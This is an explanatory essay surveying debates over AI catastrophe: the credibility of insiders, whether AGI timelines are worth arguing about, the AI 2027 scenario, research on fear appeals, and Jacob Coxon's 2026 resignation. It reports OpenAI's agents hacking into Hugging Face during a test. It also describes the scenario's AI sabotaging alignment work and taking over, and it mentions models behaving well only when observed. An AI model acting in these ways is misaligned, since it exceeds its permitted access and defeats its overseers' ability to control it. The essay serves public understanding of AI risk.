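Members of a group are more likely to repeat the same mistake if they learned from the same sources, get their money from the same donors or would lose friends by changing their minds. Such facts, unlike the members' sexual relationships, affect how much their testimony is worth. In *AI #189*, Zvi claims that people trying to halt the growing concern about AI now rely mainly on personal attacks, chiefly on effective altruists. He is a partisan in this dispute, and some of what he calls attacks may be fair questions about money.

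### Whom a non-expert should trust

David Robinson seemed to be the kind of witness the columnist at Talking Points Memo had been looking for. He led the OpenAI team that wrote the public safety reports on new models. He is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, and he doesn't come from Silicon Valley or the rationalist movement. By his own account, he joined in 2023 doubting the grand promises and the predictions of doom. Three years later, he was no longer sure the arguments about catastrophe were wrong.

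Newport's theory is that insiders are afraid because they were already afraid when they joined, but Robinson wasn't. The columnist wondered, though, whether anyone could work at such a company for three years without absorbing many of its assumptions, and thought he heard some of them in how Robinson talked about "intelligence" and "rogue behavior". Public accounts are also a selective sample, because a sceptic who becomes worried and resigns gets an essay in The Atlantic, while nobody interviews one who stays sceptical and keeps working. To learn what people find inside these companies, researchers would have to ask new employees about the risk and then ask them again a few years later, including those who became less worried.

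Robinson's testimony is strongest on what he saw for himself. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. He wants AI companies to learn from safety experts in other fields, and he wants new science to ensure that models behave well when nobody is looking. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. Robinson has little inside knowledge about whether a superintelligence would disempower humanity. The columnist rejects the idea that a model can "go rogue", comparing it to blaming paint for not drying after someone has used the wrong kind, but agrees that the companies are reckless and that society needs to exert some control.

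A non-expert can likewise trust other witnesses more about what they have seen than about what they predict, and more when they say something that hurts their own side. OpenAI's admission that its agents probably attacked Hugging Face is more credible than its assurances that it is careful. When an insider offers a p(doom) without reasons, readers have only the insider's word for it, so the doubts about interests and culture apply in full.

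Outsiders still have to rely on some testimony, because the evidence for Carlsmith's third and fourth premises now includes tests of unreleased models, and the companies decide who sees the results. Singal reports that OpenAI seriously limited METR's access when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. A reader who distrusts the companies therefore has good reason to want independent evaluators, the first step in Amodei's plan.

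Readers don't have to take Carlsmith's word for his argument, on the other hand. They can examine why power would be useful for almost any objective, or why a system might behave well only while its makers are checking, without knowing who pays him or who his friends are. Even The Blaze, after discussing Coxon's political connections at length, concedes that the case for restricting AI "must stand on evidence".

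## Whether arguing about AGI timelines is worthwhile

Much of the public argument about AI catastrophe is about dates. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* quotes Dario Amodei's prediction that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly will by 2030. It contrasts him with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, who thinks there is an even chance that AI will automate all remote work by 2045. Some people think this dispute is a waste of time. They argue that AGI is too vague to have a date, the evidence can't settle the question, the answer wouldn't change what anyone should do, and forecasters lose credibility when their dates slip.

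People who object to arguing about AGI timelines disagree about how dangerous AI is. Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that timelines were overrated as a subject of research and conversation, but he took AGI seriously and wanted governments to start regulating in earnest. Holly Elmore, who leads the protest group PauseAI US, wrote in 2025 that people should talk less about timelines and call their representatives more. She thinks the danger is already close enough to justify an indefinite pause. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also want people to stop fixating on AGI, but they expect AI to change the world slowly and under human control.

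### A date for what?

In *Please Stop Talking About AGI*, the AI researcher Jack Morris (2025) objects that a timeline implies that AGI can be measured and is sure to arrive, neither of which anyone has established. Morris compares AGI with self-driving cars. Around 2017, several companies announced that they would have fully self-driving cars within a year. They were wrong, and the field gradually stopped guessing the date and began counting how many miles a car could travel before a human had to intervene. Morris wants AI researchers to similarly track how much human input a system needs for each useful piece of work.

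Morris's measure of human input would be more informative than most arguments about AGI, but it doesn't eliminate the question of timelines. He says nobody knows whether human input will level off or eventually fall to zero, and that zero would be frightening. An estimate of when it might reach zero would itself be an AI timeline.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) after OpenAI released a model called o3, which the economist Tyler Cowen considered to be AGI and others considered a modest improvement. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The scientists of the Manhattan Project couldn't miss the moment when they succeeded, and the bomb had immediate effects on the war. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither to be true of AGI, and they find a flaw in each of the usual ways of defining it:

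- Some definitions rely on effects. OpenAI's 2018 definition, for example, requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But that depends on the world as well as on the machine. If society never lets an AI run large medical trials on people, it can't do a medical researcher's whole job, however clever it is.
- Others rely on what happens inside the system, such as whether it really understands causes. Outsiders can't easily observe that, and machines have repeatedly passed tests meant to detect it without having the quality in question.
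- The most common definitions rely on test scores, which encourage companies to build systems that do well on the tests and may be of little use elsewhere.

Other experts have lost patience with the term too. Togelius, who has written a book called *Artificial General Intelligence*, says in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (2025) that it can't be defined. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes Sam Altman saying in 2024 that he no longer thinks of AGI as "a moment in time". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. A rough idea of AGI was enough when it was far away, but now that we are closer, people using the term may mean quite different things.

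These critics are right that two people who both say "AGI by 2030" may be making different predictions, but forecasters can fix this by naming the event they are predicting. Erdil gives a date for the automation of remote work, which is a clearer target than AGI. A forecaster could also ask when AI will be able to do the whole job of an AI researcher. Carlsmith's first premise avoids the problem too, because it doesn't mention AGI.

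Narayanan and Kapoor also make the stronger claim that people who fear AGI confuse capability (what a system can do) with power (what its surroundings allow it to do). In their view, an AI able to manage a hospital has no power over patients until a hospital puts it in charge, and people can decide not to. If that is right, the fifth premise is much less likely to be true than it looks. The distinction is useful, but a system that is good at hacking can take access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor expect business incentives, backed by regulation, to keep AI under proper supervision. Those incentives didn't prevent that break-in, though the harm was far from catastrophic.

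### Evidence that fits both stories

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, set out the arguments for short and long timelines in 2025 and found no conclusive evidence for either. Most of the arguments have a plausible answer. AI models keep mastering tests soon after people invent them, but tests cover what is easy to mark, while real jobs often involve conflicting instructions and unclear results. AI that can do AI research might speed up everything else, but one study found that the biggest past advances in algorithms depended on larger computers, so automated researchers might spend much of their time waiting for chips. A machine that solves doctoral-level science problems seems close to human intelligence, but it still struggles with physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

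The best-known numerical trend has a similar weakness. METR, the group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, in human working time. In early 2025 it found that this length had doubled every seven months since 2019, but about every four months in the most recent data. BlueDot noted that models would reach month-long tasks by the end of the decade at the slower rate and by 2027 at the faster one. Newer estimates support the faster rate. METR reported in January 2026 that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, and later estimates by others are around four months. But the tasks mostly involve software, and METR says it can't reliably measure anything longer than 16 hours with its current set.

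A high score on the kind of test a sceptic cites doesn't end the argument about timelines. In April 2025 one sceptic predicted that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2030, partly because the best models scored below 5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that most people can solve. Others replied that scores on such tests often stay near zero and then jump. Something like that happened with the next version, ARC-AGI-3. The best of the leading models scored about half a per cent in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent that September. But the organisation behind the test said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI, and the sceptic had never regarded the puzzles as a test of AGI.

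*AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the most thorough case for a slow transformation. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, not unimportant. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products that use them, and spreading those products through society. They argue that the pace of each stage is limited separately, so even a sudden advance in methods would take decades to pass through the other two stages.

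Factory owners who bought electric motors saw little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, because they had to redesign their factories and retrain their workers. Safety concerns also slow adoption. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had done well in the company's own checks, but it missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during development it had been learning from doctors' diagnoses. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

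This is a strong argument that the economy won't change overnight, but a weaker one against catastrophe, because a dangerous system could cause harm before hospitals adopt it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was involved. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, disputes the speed limits. It also disputes the claims that superintelligence makes little sense and that human control would be enough without alignment.

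At a workshop in July 2025, members of the two camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future that could test their views, and to their surprise they found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) wrote with three people who had worked on AI 2027, describes the result. Both sides thought AI might beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, but might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. They also agreed that in early 2029 AI would probably not be making scientific discoveries independently. That last prediction already looks doubtful, since in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, though it warned that some could contain errors.

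If people who expect superintelligence and people who expect AI to be a technology like the internet make the same predictions for the next few years, events in those years won't show who is right. That is the best evidence for the complaint that the dispute can't be settled, but evidence may still narrow the range. The AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2022 gave 2060 as their median date for AI that outperforms people at every task. In the survey a year later, after ChatGPT, the median was 2047. The joint article also said that its writers were working on measures that would distinguish their two futures earlier.

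### Would the answer change what anyone does?

Brundage's main complaint is that most useful actions are the same on any reasonable timeline. Companies need better ways to test their models, governments need competent staff, and safety research needs doing, whether AGI is five years away or twenty. He cites his own experience at OpenAI, where he and his colleagues were confident between 2020 and 2022 that AI would get much better at producing text and images. They were right, but knowing this didn't help them prepare very much. Somebody still had to examine each system when it arrived and persuade people who had ignored the forecasts.

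Elmore adds that timelines can lead people to make worse choices. She has seen people abandon a promising project because it might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for a quicker one that turns out to be less useful. They treat the median date as a deadline after which nothing they do will count, although by definition there is an even chance that AGI arrives later. In her view, a strategy that has to change every time a company releases a model is fragile.

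Economists' standard measure of whether an answer is worth having is the value of information, which is how much more someone can expect to achieve by choosing after learning the answer than by choosing now. Suppose short and long timelines are equally likely, and a donor can fund only one project. The figures show how much good each project would do.

| Project | If timelines are short | If timelines are long | Average |
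|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| C | 11 | 13 | 12 |

If only A and B are available, the donor can expect 7 from either. If she knew which timeline was true, she would fund A in the short case and get 10, or B in the long case and get 12, for an average of 11. Knowing the timeline is therefore worth 4. But if C is available, she should fund it in either case and can expect 12 whether or not she knows the timeline, so knowing it is worth nothing.

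Nobody can tell the donor for certain whether timelines are short. Suppose she can consult a forecaster who is right three times out of four, and her only options are A and B. Following the forecaster's advice gives her an average of 9, so the advice is worth 2. It is worth something only if it could change which option she funds. A is the better choice whenever short timelines are more than 50 per cent likely, so a donor who studies the question for a year and moves from 60 to 80 per cent will still fund A.

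Brundage and Elmore both believe projects like C exist, and some probably do. The joint article in Asterisk lists policies that both camps support, including independent audits, whistleblower protections, more technical expertise in government, and a ban on letting today's AI control critical systems. These policies would be sensible whether or not AGI arrives in 2030.

Elmore's proposal, an indefinite pause, is a less convincing example. It does well if dangerous AI is close, but if AI behaves like electricity, it would delay medicines and cheaper services for little gain in safety. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. Elmore could reply that a pause is justified at any realistic level of risk. But that depends on how much harm the pause would do and how likely a catastrophe is, and timelines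 affect that likelihood.

Timelines therefore matter most for choices that are expensive or hard to reverse. A student who expects AGI in three years might leave university to work on safety now, while one who expects it in thirty would do better to finish the degree. A donor who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should value a technology that needs 30 years to take effect at less than half its usual worth, if AGI would make it irrelevant. Brundage agreed with a commenter that spending billions to support a preferred AI company or secure computing power was one exception.

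One AI safety researcher who often writes about timelines thinks it makes little difference whether someone's median estimate for AGI is 6 years away or 15. He thinks people should change their plans if the chance of *very* short timelines rises a lot, for example if the probability that AI will fully automate AI research within three years goes from 20 to 50 per cent. A change like that could lead someone to switch projects, unlike most of the changes in timelines that people argue about.

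People who replied to him defended timelines on different grounds. One said the main benefit is the model behind the date. Researchers who have already worked out how progress depends on, say, the supply of chips can interpret a new fact quickly, and people who disagree about the numbers can at least agree on which facts to watch. Elmore met a similar objection, that careful forecasts had persuaded people in government to pay attention to AGI despite their many other problems. She doubted this, because she thought forecasts frightened newcomers and invited them to quibble about the date instead of facing the evidence.

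Rob Wiblin's summary of his interview with the philosopher Toby Ord says that broad uncertainty about when AGI will arrive calls for a balanced portfolio, with some people working on problems that will be urgent if it comes soon and others on projects that need decades. Otherwise, each donor might sensibly pick the project most likely to help within ten years, leaving slower projects unfunded. A commenter on the forum copy of *Broad Timelines* thinks most people should still concentrate on short timelines, because they are riskier and more neglected, and because a world that closely resembles today's is easier to plan for. Ord agrees that work on short timelines has special advantages. He and the commenter disagree about how much of the total effort it should get, and that share depends on how likely each timeline is.

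### AI 2027 and the year in its title

*AI 2027* shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of a dated forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen wrote most of the scenario over more than a year, with part-time help from Romeo Dean, and Scott Alexander rewrote it to be more engaging before it came out in April 2025. Lifland told the podcaster Daniel Filan that many people talked about an AI takeover but hardly anyone had worked through what one would look like, and that readers find a story more pressing than an abstract argument (*50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Filan, 2026).

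In the story, AI mostly gets better at programming until the end of 2026. By early that year, it already makes AI software research 1.5 times as fast. In early 2027 it comes close to automating programming completely, and China steals the leading system from the American company OpenBrain. AI then improves itself from automated programming to superintelligence in about a year. Researchers notice signs that the system is sabotaging their alignment work, and an employee leaks the warnings to the New York Times. A committee of officials and executives has to vote on whether to slow down while China is only a few months behind.

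The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee votes to carry on, and the AI designs successors that share its goals. Robots build more robots, governments hand more decisions to the AI, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone in the biological attack that Pinker quoted. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works. The authors thought the first ending was more likely. They included the second partly to show what success might look like and partly because a single ending might have made them seem more confident than they were. They also tried to write a happy ending that didn't rely on solving alignment in two or three months, but couldn't think of one that seemed politically realistic.

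The year in the title caused more confusion than the endings. When the group started writing in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI was 2027, meaning he thought it had a 50 per cent chance of arriving by then. By the time the scenario came out, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. All of them still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

A forecaster can consistently think that one particular year is the most likely for AGI to arrive and that it will probably arrive later. Suppose she gives AGI a 15 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 and 10 per cent in each of the next three years, and spreads the rest over later decades. 2027 is the most likely year, but she thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that AGI will arrive after 2030. Few people would guess this from a title with one year in it. Even Filan, who had read the scenario closely,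 asked Lifland what was driving "that prediction".

By November 2025, according to the joint article in Asterisk, Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. In seven months, they had moved their dates two to four years later, because of events and improvements to their model. Good forecasters should change their forecasts in response to evidence, and the earlier figures are public, so anyone can check how far they moved. But a reader who remembers only the title of AI 2027 will see that year end, probably without superintelligence, and conclude that the warning was false.

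It is too early to say how wrong the scenario is. Its picture of AI taking over programming has held up fairly well, since Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it added to its products and systems in May 2026. That self-reported figure doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. The scenario's most dramatic claim, that AI would go from automated programming to superintelligence in about a year, can't be tested yet.

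The likely damage to the authors' credibility is hard to measure. If people react to a missed date as they do to false tornado warnings, the cry-wolf effect will be modest, and smaller still among readers who saw the probabilities. The scenario also reached far more people than its authors expected, and a vaguer title would probably have attracted fewer. It may still have been a mistake to put the year in the title but leave the uncertainty to the supplements.

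Sceptics can also misjudge timelines. Andrew Ng's guess of hundreds of years looks much worse now than it did in 2015. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AGI isn't a milestone, but they also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They deserve the same credit as AI 2027 for making a dated forecast that could turn out to be wrong.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

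Recent estimates of when AGI will arrive differ by more than 20 years, partly because they use different definitions of AGI. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two popular questions about AGI. The easier one is about a "weakly general" system that can pass a few tests of conversation, school mathematics and game-playing. The harder one also requires the system to pass a much stricter conversation test and assemble a complicated model car. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses an even stricter definition, which requires AI to be better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

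| Who | What must happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Three authors of AI 2027, November 2025 | AI does virtually everything people can, as well as top humans but faster and cheaper | 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| Ege Erdil, 2025 | AI automates all remote work | 2045 |
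| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |

The institute's two dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Its experts put the chance of that at 80 per cent, so their median without that assumption would be later than 2050. The institute also says that recent test results suggest its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress. People who choose to forecast AGI on Metaculus may be unusually excited about it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that narrow tests can be misleading. On another Metaculus question, forecasters were 95 per cent sure of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the criterion was performance in exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

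The table also shows how far the debate has moved. In an April essay, Toner (2025) pointed out that even "long" timelines have become short. A decade earlier, someone who thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance of advanced AI by 2036 felt obliged to defend the idea in an 8,500-word post. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought extremely capable AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, while their opponents saw no sign of it in the next 30. Now some self-described sceptics expect it in the 2030s, a prospect Toner thinks should be jarring.

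Her point applies mainly to people who follow AI closely. One reader replied that a room of computational physicists had recently laughed when asked whether AI might soon do their jobs. In a 2025 survey by the AI research association AAAI, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. But the question covered only scaling and specified no date, so a person could agree with the 76 per cent and still expect AGI by 2040 through some other method.

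The view of AI as "normal" technology can also include striking predictions. *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?* describes an interview in which Narayanan imagined company heads handing most of their big decisions to an AI adviser in the fairly near future. The post questions how such an adviser could fall far short of AGI. Narayanan might answer that the human would still be in charge. But an adviser whose advice people nearly always follow has considerable influence, and the case for existential risk is partly about whether people could stop following it.

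### Possible and urgent

Carlsmith and Bostrom both said their main arguments don't depend on a date. All six premises could be true of a system built in 2090, and AGI could arrive next year and turn out to be easy to align. Evidence about when AGI will arrive is therefore not evidence about whether it would be safe. Critics who dismiss the risk because AI 2027 was premature, and campaigners who think a fast-rising graph proves the danger, both treat a date as if it settled the other premises.

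Urgency depends on when dangerous AI will arrive and how long it takes to prepare. If it is 30 years away and learning to align it takes 25, work has to start within five years, but if it is 10 years away and alignment takes two, work can wait up to eight. Ng's 2015 claim that nobody could yet do anything productive about evil AI was about preparation as well as dates, and it was reasonable. Work done too early may be aimed at the wrong kind of machine, such as the hand-written AI that Yudkowsky expected in 2006. But some preparations, such as treaties and training for regulators, are slow and don't require much knowledge of the technology.

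Timelines also affect how large the risk is. The longer AGI takes, the more time researchers have to make aligned systems practical, which should lower the estimate for Carlsmith's third premise. Ten extra years would help only if people used them, and would help much less if AI then went from harmless to overwhelming in a few months. For this reason, the safety researcher who doubts that precise dates matter would rather argue about takeoff speed, which was also central to Clara Collier's criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares.

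## Whether frightening messages persuade or paralyse

Holly Elmore's worry that forecasts of AGI frighten newcomers is part of a broader complaint that alarm about AI defeats its own purpose. Critics expect that people who hear a machine may kill them will deny the danger, despair or stop listening, and people who react in these ways are unlikely to support safety research or regulation.

This objection is advice about how to warn people, so someone who accepts all six of Carlsmith's premises can still make it. Every warning puts somebody off, so critics have to show that a frightening one achieves less than a calmer one would have. They also need different evidence for denial than for despair, since someone in denial can be expected to give a lower estimate of the risk after hearing the warning, while someone in despair can be expected to give a high estimate and do nothing about it.

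### Managing the danger or managing the fear

Psychologists have studied the problem since at least 1953, when Janis and Feshbach described three defensive reactions to upsetting subjects. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, people may avoid thinking about the subject, become hostile to the person who raised it, or forget and play down what they heard. Health organisations still disagree about whether frightening people works. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

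A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarises the extended parallel process model, an influential theory of why some fear appeals work and others fail. In this model, people judge how serious the threat is to them, whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they are able to carry it out (self-efficacy). If both the threat and the efficacy seem high, people try to control the danger. If the threat seems high and the efficacy low, they control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, rejecting the message or deciding that the threat is exaggerated.

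Suppose a homeowner learns from a test that radon, a gas that causes lung cancer, is seeping into her house. If she also learns that a fan can remove it, she will probably call a builder to fit one. If she believes that nothing removes radon and she can't afford to move, she has a motive to decide that the test was faulty.

The pause letter of March 2023 called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A minister or the head of a laboratory could act on that, and an ordinary reader could at least sign the letter. Its weakness was response efficacy, meaning whether the action would work, because it didn't explain how anyone would verify a pause.

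The extinction statement two months later named no action, so it gave a frightened reader no guidance on what to do. The model predicts such a reader will tend to manage the fear, for example by deciding that the signatories want publicity. However, the organisers mainly wanted to make it easier for people to voice concern about severe risks, and the statement could succeed at that even if it left most readers with nothing to do.

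### Fifty years of fear appeals

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The experiments dated from 1962 to 2014, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). Each compared people who received a frightening message with others who received a less frightening one or none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

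The table gives the average effects in standard deviations. The last column converts each effect into the chance that a randomly chosen person from the frightened group moved further towards what the message recommended than one from the comparison group did. A chance of 50 per cent would mean no effect. The conversion assumes that responses follow a bell curve.

| Type of message | Effect | Chance |
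|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 58% |
| Says people can take the action, or that it works | 0.43 | 62% |
| Says neither | 0.21 | 56% |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 62% |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 56% |
| Stresses both severity and personal risk | 0.39 | 61% |
| Stresses neither | 0.12 | 53% |

Fear appeals had a modest positive effect on average. Messages that reassured people about the recommended action were about twice as effective, as the model predicts, but messages without that reassurance still helped a little. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones. That estimate is imprecise, but it gives campaigners no reason to make a moderately frightening message more frightening.

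These results are evidence against the claim that fear usually paralyses people. They are less useful for judging AI warnings, because about four-fifths of the samples concerned health, where the person who gets vaccinated or stops smoking also gets most of the benefit. A voter who writes to a legislator about AI has almost no effect alone. The paper's definition of a fear appeal also includes a recommendation, so the results don't cover warnings that recommend nothing, such as the extinction statement.

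Evidence about behaviour is scarcer than evidence about opinions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

### Sharing bad news and planting trees

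Climate change is a closer comparison with AI, since one person's effort makes little difference to either. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 ways of motivating people on 59,440 participants in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each person to a control group that read a literary passage or to one of the 11, which included a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change.

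Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for measures such as carbon taxes. They also said whether they would share a fact about meat, dairy and emissions on social media. Finally, they could complete up to eight pages of a dull task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second one. The researchers paid for a real tree each time someone completed a page.

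The gloomy message raised willingness to share by 12.1 per cent, more than any of the other ten. But its readers planted fewer trees than the control group. The message also reduced support for climate policies among people who were already doubtful or unsure about climate change, even though it made doubters more willing to share.

The methods that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete, so people may have planted fewer trees simply because they ran out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for completion time, five other methods increased planting, but the gloomy message didn't. About half of all participants completed every page of the task, so they could not have planted more trees.

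The experiment gives the critics some support. People can share a grim message widely without being persuaded to make an effort, and the message can put off the people a campaign most needs to win over. Gloomy messages did best only on sharing, so a campaigner who judges warnings by how often people share them could overrate the gloomy ones.

### Tests of AI warnings

Tests of messages about AI risk provide weaker evidence than the research on health and climate messages. In the largest randomised tests, Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments, reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe. If the headlines had caused widespread denial, those ratings should have fallen. But participants only had to rate statements, not do anything difficult.

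Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. They argue that reminders of death make people defensive, so a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attracts attention and then invites dismissal. However, 89 of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed used messages containing the word "death", and their tests did not support predictions about when such messages should fail. Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that the theme did poorly because an AI takeover is abstract. This explanation is more convincing, since most people have worried about a job or a child but nobody has lived through a takeover. Ranking last among the themes doesn't mean that a message had no effect or backfired.

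*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk that March. Nate Soares summarised his book with Yudkowsky in 13 minutes, and the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then put common counterarguments to him. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed surveys before and after. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent.

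The change was smaller than that suggests, because the survey used broad bands and 61 per cent of people chose the same one both times. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Among the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher figure afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two gave a lower figure and none gave a higher one.

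The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, there was no control group, and one of the two researchers was promoting his book. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Still, the newcomers, whom critics would expect to recoil, showed no sign of denial.

The other evidence is even thinner. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people read a three-minute article on superintelligence. Afterwards, 52 per cent were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56 per cent were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women held that July and August. One storyline worked with all four groups. It started with jobs, children, privacy and data centres, moved on to the Hugging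 Face attack, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups help a campaign choose its words, but they are too small to predict how a country will react.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked for three years there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. In a thread on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes the thread at length.

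Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He added that current models were not an extinction threat. Coxon told CNN the same, saying the worst they could do was perhaps to hack into something and damage infrastructure. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, also backed Coxon.

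Coxon's evidence was mainly about what his colleagues believed. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and hadn't seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, though he feared it would as the race intensified. He left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so nobody could easily accuse him of talking up their value.

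The thread drew more than 125 million views, far more than earlier warnings, though views don't show how many people saw it or agreed with it. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares it with Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about 1 million. Both men were more senior than Coxon. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical, but in the line he quotes, Leike complains that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Coxon's talk of everyone dying was far more frightening, and the climate experiment suggests that people share frightening messages more readily.

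Tone can't be the whole explanation, since Sharma had written that the world was in peril. Named colleagues immediately confirmed what Coxon said, and Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* adds that AI safety groups quickly amplified his posts. The public was also already angry with the industry when he posted. According to Lichtenberg, most Americans came to oppose data centres only in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. By September, polls found that at least 71 per cent opposed having one nearby, and 77 per cent worried about electricity prices.

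Luck may also have played a part. Lichtenberg cites the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim, true or false, seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so they repeat it and more people hear it. A small accident, such as which accounts share a post first, can start a cascade.

Politicians reacted within days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. But Jensen Huang, though he admired Coxon's courage, called predictions of Armageddon irresponsible. President Trump said the only guardrail America needed was a "strong and smart" president, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as fearmongering.

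Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, had a meeting planned with one member of Congress, and about six came. Zvi quotes his account of their questions, which included "How much time do we have?" and "What do we do?" The second is about efficacy, and according to the extended parallel process model, frightened people ask it. Legislators can do more about AI than almost anyone else who read Coxon's thread, so under the model they should be among the most likely to act. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, but his thread gave most readers little to do.

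### Worried, but about other things first

Concern is how worrying people find an issue when a pollster asks about it, while salience is how high they rank it among everything else they care about. A voter may agree that the local bridge is unsafe and still choose a candidate based on tax policy.

People told pollsters they were concerned about AI well before Coxon resigned. Kestin and Soares cite a YouGov poll from July 2023 in which 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the wording of the extinction statement. Trippenbach and colleagues report that the share of people concerned about losing control of AI held steady at about 60 per cent across various polls up to 2025. But when they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

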